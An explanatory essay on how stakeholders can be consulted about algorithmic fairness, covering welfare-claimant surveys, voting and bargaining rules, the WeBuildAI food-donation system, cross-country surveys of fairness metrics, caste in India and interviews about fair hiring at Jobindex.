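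In the representative American survey, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points, and claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points. The British survey paid people 3p for each guess within five points of the other group's average. Claimants' guesses in that survey were off by only 0.9 points, which could be due to chance, but non-claimants' guesses were still 4.2 points too high. Non-claimants who knew claimants, had claimed other benefits or expected to claim soon were not detectably more accurate.

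Dong and colleagues conclude that claimants understand non-claimants better than the reverse. The British survey supports this, but the two American ones are less clear. The margins of error overlap in the representative survey, and in the third survey claimants misjudged how much accuracy mattered to non-claimants about as badly as non-claimants misjudged how much speed mattered to claimants. It is safer to conclude that outsiders can guess wrong even when paid to guess correctly, so claimants themselves have to be asked. All three samples came from an online panel, which will miss some claimants. The researchers are now using Statistics Denmark's infrastructure to reach vulnerable groups in Denmark, according to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025).

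### Nine people and three winners

The employer with 30 offers to divide between groups A and B could put the choice to a vote. Suppose it invites nine people, who rank the three splits like this:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Equal opportunity (24–6) | Equal rates (20–10) | Equal numbers (15–15) |
| 3 | Equal numbers | Equal rates | Equal opportunity |
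| 2 | Equal rates | Equal numbers | Equal opportunity |

Under plurality voting, which counts only first choices, equal opportunity wins with four votes. A runoff drops the option with the fewest first choices, equal rates, and its two supporters move to equal numbers, which wins 5–4. The Borda count gives two points for a first choice, one for a second and none for a last. Equal rates wins with 11 points, while equal opportunity and equal numbers get 8 each.

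So an employer that has seen the rankings can get any of the three results by choosing the voting rule. It should announce the rule before anyone votes. The Borda count is the easiest to defend here because it selects equal rates, which nobody ranks last and which a majority prefers to each of the other options, by 5–4 and 6–3.

If the employer then invites four more people who agree with the first four, the Borda scores become 16 for equal opportunity, 15 for equal rates and 8 for equal numbers. Equal opportunity now wins because of who was invited, although nobody has changed their mind. With only three extra people, it would have tied with equal rates. Equal opportunity would also win under the other two rules, because eight of the 13 people now rank it first.

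The employer could have achieved the same result without inviting anyone, by counting each of the original four votes twice. Sampling and weighting both determine how much influence each group has. A survey that recruits claimants and non-claimants in equal numbers, as the British one did, gives claimants far more influence on the average answer than their share of the population would.

### Models that vote on food donations

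People can vote once on a criterion, but software can also hold a vote on every decision if it has a model of how each person would vote. *WeBuildAI* (2019) describes such a system, which Lee, Kusbit and colleagues built with 412 Food Rescue. Volunteers for this Pittsburgh charity drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers chose a recipient for each donation, and on busy days each dispatcher handled more than 100. They often made the convenient choice, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to reduce the dispatchers' workload and spread the food more equitably, but its staff were unsure how to balance need against driving distance.

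Over a year, the researchers worked with 23 participants: three staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six from donor organisations and six volunteers (counting a couple who answered together as one). Fifteen completed all the individual sessions.

Each participant first made 40 to 50 choices, each between two hypothetical recipients. The recipients differed in travel time, size, the type of food on offer, how recently and how often they had received donations, and the poverty, income and food access of their clients' neighbourhoods. Software used these choices to estimate how much weight the participant gave each factor. A recipient's score was the weighted sum of these factors.

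In the next session, participants wrote their own scoring rule by giving points to each factor. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to update their estimated model. Finally, participants saw both of their models without labels and chose the one that represented them better. Of the 15 who reached this step, ten chose the estimated model and five chose the rule they had written. One staff member had favoured poor neighbourhoods when writing a rule but travel time when comparing recipients. She chose the estimated model because she thought travel time mattered more in practice.

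For each new donation, every participant's model ranked all the eligible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings. With 380 recipients, a model's first choice would get 379 points, its second 378, and so on. The votes were weighted by group. All but one of the participants who discussed the weights thought that a group's influence should depend on its role, and the average of their proposals gave staff 46% of the vote, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Because there were only three staff, each counted about five times as much as someone from a recipient organisation. The system showed the 12 highest-scoring recipients to the dispatcher, who made the decision.

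Lee and colleagues tested the models on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018.

| Measure | Dispatchers' actual choices | Models' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 = all get the same, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
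| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Spreading donations evenly is easy, and choosing recipients at random did so better than the models, with an inequality score of 32. The models' more impressive result was that they sent more food to poorer areas while requiring shorter drives. However, the simulation applied only some of the constraints dispatchers face. It checked opening hours and food types, but not whether anyone would answer the phone. The researchers also did not compare the result with an algorithm designed by the staff alone, so whoever wrote the rule, the gains may have come from applying it consistently and considering need.

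The people who ate the food had no vote, because the charity had no contact details for them and Lee and colleagues thought these people knew too little about the delivery process to weigh its effects on everyone. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. These staff surely know their clients better than most non-claimants know claimants, but the British survey is a reason not to rely on this, since non-claimants who knew claimants guessed no better than those who didn't. The charity's own staff had similarly misjudged its volunteers. They assumed that volunteers mainly wanted short drives, but the volunteers' models varied, and some gave recipients' needs as much weight as travel time.

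Participants generally thought the process made the algorithm and the charity fairer. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff cared less than she did about poverty and access to food.

The charity later adopted a ranking tool for its dispatchers, Suggested Nonprofits on the Food Rescue Hero platform, but apparently without the voting. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* traces the tool to research with Lee. The tool removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then moves those that are nearby or haven't had a donation for a while up the list. The description doesn't mention stakeholders' models or votes, and it explains that the tool leaves out food insecurity data because coverage is patchy where the platform operates. A lead dispatcher at 412 Food Rescue credits the tool with spreading donations to newer and underserved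 organisations, but Food Rescue Hero gives no figures for this.

### When a majority outvotes the people at risk

In every stakeholder group in Pittsburgh, the average model favoured short distances and recipients in greater need, and participants differed mainly over how much weight to give each. Lee and colleagues left open how their method would work if opinions were polarised.

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analysed what happens when two groups have conflicting preferences and a model decides using the average of everyone's weights. Other researchers had proposed this rule, which is simpler than the Borda count, for turning the public's answers to self-driving-car dilemmas into a policy.

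Think of each group's weights as an arrow. The two arrows point the same way if the groups always agree and in opposite directions if they never do. If the angle between the arrows is φ, the groups disagree about φ ÷ 180° of all cases. When a minority makes up a share α of the population, the averaged arrow is at an angle ψ from the majority's, where

tan ψ = α sin φ ÷ (1 − α + α cos φ)

The minority wins ψ ÷ φ of the disputed cases, and this share falls as the groups disagree more. For a minority that makes up 20% of the population, as claimants did in the representative American survey, the share is about 16% if the groups disagree about half of all cases and about 6% if they disagree about five cases in six.

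These figures assume that everyone answers honestly. If people can exaggerate, the majority can always overstate its preferences enough to cancel the minority's influence. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever there is a stable outcome, in which neither group could do better by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. There may be no stable outcome if the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed.

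Other rules have their own problems. Taking the median of each weight removes any individual's incentive to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute, even if everyone is honest. Random dictatorship picks one person by lottery and applies their preferences. Nobody has a reason to lie, and a 20% minority has a 20% chance of prevailing, but the rule ignores everyone else's preferences. An employer would also struggle to explain to a rejected applicant why it had chosen its definition of fairness by lottery.

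Real groups are not unanimous, and the welfare surveys found wide variation within both groups. Feffer and colleagues assumed unanimity for simplicity, but they argue that the problem remains when opinions within a group vary. Voters can also manipulate the Borda count by misstating their preferences. In the vote among 13 people, equal opportunity beat equal rates by 16 points to 15. If two of the three people who favour equal numbers pretend that equal rates is their first choice, equal rates wins by 17 to 16, and they avoid the result they like least. Lee and colleagues thought this tactic was unlikely to help voters in their system, because each model would vote on many donations that nobody could predict, but a single vote on a fairness criterion lacks that protection.

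### Weights, vetoes and rights

One way to protect a minority is to give the people most at risk more weight, and a little extra may be enough. If each of the five people who opposed equal opportunity in the 13-person vote had 1.2 votes, equal rates would win again, by 16.4 to 16. But when such a small change reverses the result, whoever sets the weights may be deciding the outcome, and may not base them on who has most to lose. In Pittsburgh, for example, participants gave the staff the most weight because the staff ran the operation and knew it best.

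Software can make the choice of how to combine conflicting answers easier to see. *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) proposes a system that estimates how satisfied each stakeholder would be with each possible decision. It then tries several formulas for trading off stakeholders' satisfaction and picks the one that scores best on measures the user has chosen. If the user is the employer, its choice of measures will strongly affect which compromise the system picks. The method also assumes that stakeholders report their preferences honestly. An employer could still use the same idea to test a range of weights and publish whether the resulting decision changes.

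A veto protects a minority more reliably than extra voting weight does, because it works no matter how many people are on the other side. If each of the three blocs in the original vote could veto its last choice, only equal rates would remain, and inviting four more supporters of equal opportunity would not change the result.

A veto also changes negotiation, in which the parties bargain until they all accept a deal. The deal they accept depends on what each will get if the talks fail. Suppose an employer and representatives of group B score the three splits out of 10. If they can't agree, the employer keeps its old procedure, which is worth 5 to the employer and 1 to the representatives. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard model from game theory, predicts that they will choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over no deal.

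| Split | Score for employer | Score for group B's representatives | Product if the old procedure is the fallback | Product if group B can block all hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24–6 | 10 | 2 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 10 × 2 = 20 |
| 20–10 | 6 | 5 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| 15–15 | 1 | 10 | Employer refuses | 1 × 10 = 10 |

If the old procedure is the fallback, the model predicts a 24–6 split. If group B's representatives can block hiring altogether, an outcome worth 0 to both sides, it predicts 20–10. Both sides value each split as before, but the employer can no longer fall back on a procedure it likes. Without the power to block, negotiation tends to favour whoever is comfortable with the status quo.

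Vetoes also have drawbacks. If one bloc in the vote had ranked equal rates last, the three vetoes could have eliminated every option. Blocking an AI system may also leave people with something worse, because human officials can discriminate too, as Dong and colleagues point out.

Another protection is a right that no vote can override. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting democratic control of algorithms to decisions consistent with principles everyone can accept, but it is difficult to agree on those principles. Curto and Comim (2023), in *SAF*, propose that any agreement between stakeholders should at least satisfy demographic parity. In the example of the 30 offers, only the 20–10 split does, so the nine voters would have nothing left to decide. People who favour equal opportunity would reasonably object that adopting this rule means rejecting their view.

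A right to an explanation or an appeal leaves more for participants to decide, because it doesn't depend on a particular fairness metric. It may not make a system more popular. In the British survey, telling some participants that rejected claimants could appeal to a public servant did not significantly change their willingness to let AI decide. But wrongly rejected claimants need a way to appeal even if it doesn't make the system more popular.

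### Reaching an agreement through discussion

Voting and bargaining over a fixed list of options can't produce a better option. Deliberation can, because participants exchange reasons and information before they decide, and may change their minds or revise the question. Citizens' juries, including some on criminal justice, work this way. In the hiring example, instead of choosing among the original three splits, somebody might suggest replacing the degree requirement with a practical test, the change that let one split satisfy both equal rates and equal opportunity.

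Feffer and colleagues cite research suggesting that discussion combined with voting can produce better outcomes than voting alone. But confident speakers and senior people can dominate a discussion, and someone who depends on the employer for a job may keep quiet. If the discussion ends without agreement, the group still needs a way to decide.

Curto and Comim's proposal, the Stakeholders' Agreement on Fairness, is an attempt to build discussion into the whole development process. It has nine steps, numbered from zero, which in hiring might look like this:

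| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0. Agree on aims | The development team assesses likely harms and identifies everyone affected. They agree on fairness objectives and decide whether the employer needs the system at all. |
| 1. Define needs | The team records what applicants and recruiters need, and justifies any ranking of those needs. |
| 2. Start the project | The employer forms a diverse team, which lists the risks of bias. |
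| 3. Frame the problem | Job seekers join design sessions and describe how hiring has excluded them. |
| 4. Prepare the data | The team looks for biased records and for facts that stand in for something else. |
| 5. Program the model | Developers correct for biases that conflict with the agreed objectives. |
| 6. Test | The team tests each risk and revises the system using applicants' feedback. |
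| 7. Launch | Stakeholders help check the system, and the employer publishes measures of its effects. |
| 8. Monitor | Stakeholders review the results, and the process starts again when the system changes. |

The most important feature is the option at step 0 to conclude that the system is unnecessary and should not be built. Curto and Comim also set a demanding test of whether participation has worked, requiring that the system meet the agreed objectives and that the stakeholders assess the process positively. They recommend starting with a pilot project with clearly identified stakeholders.

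They acknowledge that nobody had yet tested the process. They expect disagreements and want the development team to help the parties reach terms acceptable to all, but provide no rule for a deadlock. The same team decides who counts as a legitimate stakeholder and makes the first assessment of harms before it consults anyone outside. A developer who doesn't want to hear from rejected applicants could therefore shape the agreement by leaving them off the list.

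## How much does perceived fairness vary between cultures?

An employer that uses the same hiring tool in several countries could ask people in each one what is fair, or ask once and apply the answer everywhere. Until recently, there was little evidence to guide that choice. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies of how fair people find algorithmic decisions. Twenty-three came from the United States, and only four collected data in more than one country.

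Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) compared preferences for fairness metrics by surveying 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States. They recruited participants through a marketing company and matched each sample to the country's population by age and gender. The questionnaire took about half an hour and explained four metrics under plain names. Three were demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. The fourth, "equal number", requires selecting the same number of people from each group, however many applied, as in the 15–15 split of the 30 offers. Researchers rarely study this metric, but the team included it because of its link to affirmative action.

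Respondents then read three scenarios. In the first, a sales company is hiring from a pool with far more men than women, and men have sold more in the past. In the second, a teacher is giving awards for art projects and knows that students whose parents are artists may have had help. In the third, a sales company is giving mid-year awards. Most of its employees are men, but women have had better year-end sales. For each scenario, respondents rated every metric and then picked one, or said they would use a different rule.

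| Country | Passed the comprehension check, out of 1,000 | Most chosen metric | Same choice in all three scenarios | Three different choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 512 | Equalized odds | 37% | 14% |
| France | 241 | Equal number | 35% | 15% |
| Japan | 496 | Equal opportunity | 40% | 15% |
| United States | 284 | Equal opportunity | 30% | 19% |

Country made more difference than any other attribute. Men leaned slightly towards demographic parity and women towards equalized odds. Within each country, followers of the main religion chose much as non-religious people did, while people of the same religion in different countries chose differently. The Japanese and American answers were the most alike, although Sasaki and colleagues had expected China to resemble Japan, and France to resemble the United States. Dividing the countries into East and West would therefore have predicted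 the results badly.

The researchers suggest that French respondents chose equal numbers because affirmative action in France aims to balance genders and races in employment. The part about race is doubtful, since they did not ask French respondents about their ethnicity, on the grounds that French law forbids it. Gender balance is a more plausible explanation because the idea is at least familiar in France, which has required political parties to field equal numbers of men and women in many elections since 2000.

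### How solid are the national favourites?

The analysis covers only the 1,533 of the 4,000 respondents who answered at least four of eight comprehension questions correctly. In France, fewer than one in four did, so the remaining 241 French respondents are an unusual group, regardless of how representative the original sample was.

Passing also does not prove that someone understood the options. Each question had four possible answers, so a person who guessed every time had about a one in nine chance of getting four or more right. If everyone who didn't understand the metrics guessed this way, up to 97 of the 241 French respondents who passed could have been guessing, and up to 92 of the 284 Americans. The share would be much lower in China and Japan, at about one in eight. Half the questions were about the two simplest metrics, equal number and demographic parity, so a respondent could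 pass without understanding the other two. That respondent would then have good reason to choose one of the simple ones.

"Equal number" was the simplest option and came first in the list of answers. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that the French may have chosen it because it was easy to understand, or because they were answering at random and picked the first option. The four countries differed less when respondents rated each metric separately than when they had to choose one. French respondents liked all four metrics about equally, while people in the other countries rated equal number slightly lower than the rest but accepted most of the metrics as suitable.

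A more basic problem is that the English questionnaire, as printed, explains demographic parity in almost the same words as equal number, including the example of selecting 100 men and 100 women. A correct worked example follows, but anyone who relied on the text would have thought the two metrics were the same. In the art scenario, the description of equalized odds sounds like a plan to give some awards to undeserving students, so American respondents may have rejected the wording more than the metric.

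Education could also explain part of the national difference. About 69% of the Chinese sample had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 42% in France, 30% in the United States and 27% in Japan. Across the survey, people who hadn't finished high school were among the groups that chose equal numbers more often. But education can't be the whole explanation, because the Japanese sample had the smallest share of graduates and still preferred equal opportunity.

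Between 60% and 70% of respondents changed their choice at least once over the three scenarios. The other 30% to 40% gave the same answer every time. Only 4% would have done so if everyone had picked at random among the five answers, so the responses weren't purely random, although always ticking the first answer would also look like a consistent preference. The hiring and employee-award scenarios are both about men and women at a sales company, yet only 44% to 55% of people in each country chose the same metric for both. Some may have switched because men had the better sales record in one scenario and women in the other. An employer that asked only about hiring would not learn that many people choose a different metric for awards.

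Sasaki and colleagues report no significance tests. In samples this small, if a third of people choose a metric, the French and American shares could easily differ by as much as eight percentage points by chance. Earlier surveys of Americans also produced different results. Sasaki and colleagues cite Srivastava and colleagues, whose respondents mostly chose demographic parity for predicting crime and skin cancer, and Cheng and colleagues, whose interviewees slightly preferred equalized odds for assessing the risk of child maltreatment. Equal opportunity came first in the four-country survey, so three studies of mainly American opinion have had three different metrics come first. The studies varied in their topics and the options they offered, but if those differences can change which metric people prefer within one country, a difference between countries in a single survey is weak evidence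 of a difference in culture.

Newer research mostly addresses other questions. *The Impact of AI Usage in HRM on Interpersonal Justice* compared reactions to AI in personnel selection in India and Germany. It measured justice by how considerately a process treats applicants, and its main finding was that using AI made employers seem more innovative, especially to Germans. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) surveyed people in Bangladesh, mainly university students, in two languages. Their judgments of fairness depended on how much harm they expected, who they were and how transparent the system was. The study is useful for designing a survey in Bangladesh, but it did not include a second country for comparison.

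### Six dollars for two workers

Economists have much better evidence on the related question of when people accept that one person gets more than another. In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 65,000 people in 60 countries to make the same kind of decision. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, these countries contain about 80% of the world's population.

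*Fairness Across the World*, a 2020 draft by Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, describes the experiment, which was part of Gallup's 2018 World Poll. Each participant decided the pay of two real people who had done a job online. One worker had $6, adjusted for local prices, and the other had nothing. The participant could leave the pay as it was, move $1.50 to the worker who had nothing, or split the money equally. Some participants were told that a lottery had decided who got the $6, and others that it had gone to the more productive worker. For a third group, a lottery had again decided, but half of any money they moved would be lost.

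Most people cared far more about why one worker had more money than about what it would cost to redistribute it. The researchers scored each decision from 0 for an equal split to 1 for leaving one worker with everything. Telling people the winner had earned the money raised the average score by 0.26, while making redistribution costly raised it by only 0.05.

Participants from different countries disagreed mainly about inequality caused by luck. When a lottery had decided the outcome, Norwegians left the least inequality and the Chinese left the most, with the Vietnamese and Indians leaving almost as much as the Chinese. More participants accepted inequality based on merit, and the national averages were closer together. Each participant saw only one version of the experiment, so the researchers couldn't tell what any individual believed, but they could estimate how many people in a country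 held each of three views.

Suppose 30% of a country's participants leave the winner ahead when the winner was lucky, and 80% do so when the winner was more productive. The researchers call the 30% libertarians, because they accept even inequality that comes from luck. The 50-point difference is the share of meritocrats, who accept rewards for merit but not for luck. The remaining 20% are egalitarians, who want equal pay in both cases.

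In an earlier experiment by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, Americans accepted significantly more inequality than Norwegians in identical situations. As Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Attitudes to inequality*, the two countries had similar shares of meritocrats, but the United States had more libertarians and Norway more egalitarians. Across the 60 countries, meritocrats were more common in richer ones and quite rare in China and India.

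These results don't fit the four-country survey very well. In the 2020 draft, the effect of merit was second smallest in China and thirteenth largest in France. That makes it surprising that French respondents to the survey preferred equal numbers, which ignores who is qualified, and that Chinese respondents preferred equalized odds, which compares qualified people with each other. People may judge fairness between two workers differently from fairness between two groups of applicants, or the French preference may come more from the questionnaire than from French views of fairness. The distribution experiment is better evidence that cultures differ, because it is far larger and measured real decisions about money, but it doesn't show which metric an employer should use.

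Participants may also have understood the question differently. In Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, says that people in some cultures don't believe in luck because they think everything that happens has a meaning. They may think the lottery winner was meant to have the money. However, the gap between Norway and China also appears in an experiment described in *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025), in which over 6,000 adults in Norway and Shanghai decided whether to share a reward between two children who had done the same task. Norwegians were far more likely to divide it equally. According to Tungodden, the Chinese participants accepted almost as much inequality from luck among five-year-olds as among adults, while the Norwegians accepted almost none.

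People who agree about luck and merit can still disagree about hiring, because they may have different beliefs about how applicants became qualified. In the experiment, participants knew exactly why one worker had more. In the example of the 30 offers, someone who thinks group A's 60 qualified applicants worked harder will probably support giving all qualified applicants an equal chance. Someone who thinks they went to better schools may object, on the same principle that only merit should count. An employer that records only which metric people prefer will mistake this disagreement about facts for a difference in values.

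### Disagreement within a country

Different national favourites can coexist with almost the same range of opinion. Here are invented results for two countries.

| Preferred metric | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Equal number | 40% | 20% |
| Demographic parity | 25% | 25% |
| Equal opportunity | 20% | 35% |
| Equalized odds | 15% | 20% |

The most common preference is for equal numbers in X and equal opportunity in Y, but people within each country often disagree. Two people picked at random from X would agree only 29% of the time, and two from Y 27% of the time. One person from each country would agree 24% of the time, which is only slightly less often. You can therefore predict very little about what an applicant thinks is fair from knowing that they come from X.

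Bechert and Osberg (2026), in *Great Plains, Few Peaks*, find that beliefs about fair pay differ within countries as well as between them. They think the more interesting comparison is between each country's egalitarian majority and its inegalitarian minority, because the distance between the two varies from country to country, which an average would hide.

Perceived fairness also varies with people's circumstances, which matters when choosing whom to ask. Almås and colleagues report that richer people within a country are more meritocratic, and that Norwegian 15-year-olds from poor, less educated families were more likely than others to divide earnings equally. They also describe research by Barr and colleagues, in which people who had been unemployed were less willing to accept that someone had earned a larger share. An employer that asks its French recruiters what the French think is fair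 may therefore get the view of people in work, when many applicants have no job. The welfare surveys by Dong and colleagues suggest a similar problem.

### Caste and the borrowed audit

Surveys about metrics start from a given pair of groups, such as men and women. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) argues that the groups, the data and the remedies all differ between countries. The Google Research team interviewed 36 researchers, activists, lawyers and other experts with 10 to 30 years' experience of working with marginalised Indian communities or on social justice. They also analysed AI projects, policies and news coverage in India.

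Their main example is caste, a ranked social identity that people inherit at birth and usually marry within. An employer that copied an American audit would compare men with women and one racial group with another. Its tool could pass both tests and still rank Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, below equally skilled applicants from higher castes. Removing caste from the data wouldn't prevent this, because a surname or home village can reveal it. Without a record of applicants' castes, the employer also couldn't measure the gap. Sambasivan and colleagues cite Indian studies of caste discrimination in job applications, wages and farm loans.

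India also has its own idea of a fair outcome, reserving a fixed share of government jobs and university places for disadvantaged castes and tribes. Suppose a reservation gave group B 12 of the 30 offers, or 40%. The selection rates would be 18% for group A and 24% for group B, and qualified applicants' chances of an offer would be 30% and 80%. This 18–12 split satisfies none of the metrics in the four-country survey. Group B's share of the population or a long history of exclusion might justify the 40%, but neither appears in the employer's applicant data.

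Gaps in the data are a problem for every fairness metric. According to Sambasivan and colleagues, half of Indians had no internet access at the time of writing, and models typically fitted middle-class men, who leave the most digital records. A tool could select the same share of men and women, or of each caste, among people who apply online, but the calculation would leave out anyone who couldn't apply online, even if their exclusion was unfair.

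The third difference is in remedies. In the United States, several cities banned or paused facial recognition after researchers showed that it worked worse for some groups. Sambasivan and colleagues point out that this required, among other things, public datasets, freedom of information laws, journalists who followed the subject and companies that responded to complaints. They found much less of this in India, where officials and the media tended to treat AI as something to aspire to, and developers gave users little recourse when systems went wrong. In their view, adjusting a model's outputs to a local metric would be "window dressing" as long as the people the model harms cannot challenge it.

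The argument is stronger than the survey results because it doesn't depend on Indians having a different sense of fairness. A Dalit applicant and a Black American applicant might both want an equal chance for equal ability and would still need different audits. The study's weakness is that its interviewees were experts speaking about marginalised communities. Interviewing experts was a reasonable way to begin, but it can't replace asking Dalit job seekers.

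### One system in several countries

For a deployer, the case for local criteria is strongest when choosing which groups to check for unfair treatment. An audit by race and sex misses caste in India, and in France the deployer may be unable to collect data on race. The vendor can't work out from its head office which groups are at risk in each country. It needs to ask people there, and some of them should belong to the groups most at risk.

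The case for letting each country's majority choose the metric is weaker. A survey can establish what people think is fair, but a majority can be wrong, and caste discrimination lasted for centuries with wide support. A high tolerance of luck in China also doesn't excuse a hiring tool that makes arbitrary mistakes there, because someone who lets a stranger keep a $6 lottery prize has not agreed to lose a job through a software error. And if local opinion were enough to justify a criterion, companies would be tempted to run surveys until they found a country where the cheapest option was popular.

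Local opinion should still matter. When two defensible criteria conflict, as with COMPAS, the people who will live with the result have a better claim to choose between them than a vendor abroad does. Letting them choose only makes sense if some options are ruled out before anyone is consulted.

That is the argument for a common set of minimum rights. These might prohibit treating people worse because of birth, including their sex, race or caste. They might also guarantee that applicants are told when software has scored them, given a reason if they are rejected, and allowed to appeal to a person who can reverse the decision. These rights don't require French and Japanese applicants to agree on a metric, whereas Curto and Comim's minimum of demographic parity does.

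Critics of universal rights object that these rights are often Western standards presented as universal. Sambasivan and colleagues show that this is a real risk, since most research on algorithmic fairness draws on American law and Western philosophy, and some traditional societies care more about repairing harm than about fairness. They want global approaches that respond to local needs rather than a separate ethics for every country, though they accept that some principles are specific to their context. A ban on caste discrimination, for example, is not a foreign standard in India. The country's constitution contains one, and B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit leader whose thought informs their paper, chaired the committee that drafted the constitution.

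A harder objection is that the minimum protections may not work in practice. An appeal is worth little if nobody reads it, and a ban on caste discrimination does nothing if nobody can test for it. Where few journalists and researchers can expose a bad system, the deployer would have to arrange some of the scrutiny they provide elsewhere, for example by giving independent testers access to the tool and publishing how many appeals succeed.

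Local criteria also stop working when people from different countries compete for the same jobs. If an employer hires remote staff from France and Japan through a single list of 30 offers, it can't use equal numbers for the French and equal opportunity for the Japanese, because each offer to one applicant leaves one fewer for the others. A shared pool also creates new groups to compare. *Invisible Filters* reports that language models gave consistently lower scores to transcripts of 100 Indian job interviews than to transcripts of 100 British ones. A tool like this might treat men and women equally within each country and still put most of the Indian applicants below the cut-off. A panel that considered only its own country's applicants wouldn't see the problem.

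## What happened when job seekers, recruiters and employers were asked about fair hiring?

*Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (Kaya and Bogers, 2025) asked people connected with a hiring system already in use, whereas the surveys of fairness metrics described so far asked about imaginary employers. The system belongs to Jobindex, a recruitment agency that runs Denmark's largest job portal. Companies pay the agency to find candidates, and its recruiters search a database of more than 160,000 CVs, contact promising people and encourage them to apply. Before a recruiter starts searching, software scores how well each CV matches the job advert and suggests those with the highest scores.

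Kaya works for Jobindex and the IT University of Copenhagen, where Bogers also works. They held 40 interviews of 30 to 45 minutes each.

| Group | Interviews | Who found them |
|---|---|---|
| Jobindex recruiters | 10 | Their team leaders |
| Other Jobindex staff, half of them in sales | 16 | Managers, who suggested colleagues |
| Job seekers | 9 | A survey of the agency's own panel |
| Companies | 5 | The agency's sales representatives |

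Of the 40 participants, 26 worked for the agency and only nine were job seekers, the people a system like this might rank. Seven of those nine were men. The researchers recruited every group through Jobindex, and someone who distrusted the agency would probably not have joined its panel. Most of the companies they approached had no time or no interest.

Of the 246 people who replied to the survey used to find those nine, 74 said they had experienced discrimination or unfair treatment while looking for work. When asked why they thought it had happened, they named age far more often than any other reason, followed by gender.

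### From individuals to groups

The interviewers began by asking what fairness meant in hiring. Most people said that anyone who can do the job should have the same chance, whatever their age, sex or origin. This is individual fairness, in which similarly qualified people are treated similarly. They disagreed about what counts as a qualification. One sales manager wanted to include personality, and another included cultural fit. Two sales managers thought of fairness to companies, and said that a small firm should be able to reach the same candidates as a famous one. Only one of the 40 people interviewed, a recruiter, mentioned fairness to both candidates and companies.

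Later in the interview, participants had to say how they would check whether a list of 20 recommended candidates was fair. Many now talked about groups and wanted, for example, to compare the share of women on the list with the share of women among everyone qualified. Kaya and Bogers describe this as a shift from individual to group fairness. But some of the shift may have come from the interview itself. Between the two questions, Kaya and Bogers had read out their own definition, which was about recruiters or software performing differently for different groups, and had described a search for an IT manager in which all the top results were men.

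This may not have been a change of mind. A job seeker can believe that only individual merit should count and still need to compare groups to find out whether it did, because one person's rejection proves very little.

Few people wanted quotas. One job seeker fully supported equal numbers for each group, and a company representative thought quotas might be necessary in some fields. Two job seekers objected, one of them pointing out that a list of nurses that was 50% men would over-represent men. Four of the nine job seekers wanted a diverse list, which is a looser requirement.

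Kaya and Bogers then matched what people had said to existing metrics.

| What people wanted to check | Metric | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the list reflects the qualified people available | Conditional demographic parity | Selection rates of groups, among qualified people only |
| Who appears near the top | Skew | A group's share of the top places and its share of the pool |
| Whether the list is varied | Category-based diversity | The mix of ages, genders and so on |
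| How many job seekers ever get recommended | Coverage | People recommended and people available |
| Whether small companies get equal service | Company parity | Average number of candidates contacted for small and large companies |

Conditional demographic parity matched the interviews best. When the condition is being qualified, it amounts to equal opportunity, which the 24–6 split satisfied in the example of the 30 offers. It needs to be used with the second metric because it doesn't measure the order in which candidates are listed. Suppose 80 men and 20 women are qualified, and the software recommends 16 men and four women. Both groups have a selection rate of 20%, but if the women are in the last four places, a recruiter who stops after ten CVs sees only men. One recruiter admitted to getting distracted at around the twentieth CV.

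### What the metrics left out

Kaya and Bogers also combined people's answers into a definition of individual fairness, under which all job seekers who are qualified for a job should have the same probability of being shown to recruiters, contacted or applying. Taken literally, this is incompatible with a system that always recommends the highest scores, because qualified people further down the ranking have no chance of appearing. To meet it, Jobindex would have to rotate or randomise the qualified candidates. One job seeker came close to suggesting this, saying that randomising is easier when hundreds of people qualify.

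The definition leaves open who decides what "qualified" means, which characteristics should make no difference, and what to do about information that stands in for them. Kaya and Bogers acknowledge these gaps and the risk that a metric limited to qualified people perpetuates past discrimination.

Three of the nine job seekers said that fairness meant getting feedback from the company. One wanted "a decent reject" that gave reasons. None of the five metrics measures this, since an employer could satisfy all of them without replying to anyone. The request is harder to meet at Jobindex than at an ordinary employer, because people the software ranks too low for a recruiter to notice never learn about the job and get no rejection.

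The most troubling answers came from staff who dealt with customers. They described companies that did not want recent graduates or people close to retirement, and companies that did not want women with small children or women who might soon take maternity leave. Kaya and Bogers report these experiences but did not use them directly to select metrics. If a recruiter follows such a request, the discrimination happens after the software has made its recommendations, so a check on the software alone will miss it. The researchers propose applying the same metrics to the recruiters' manual choices, which would help but would not reveal discrimination against mothers unless the agency knew who had children.

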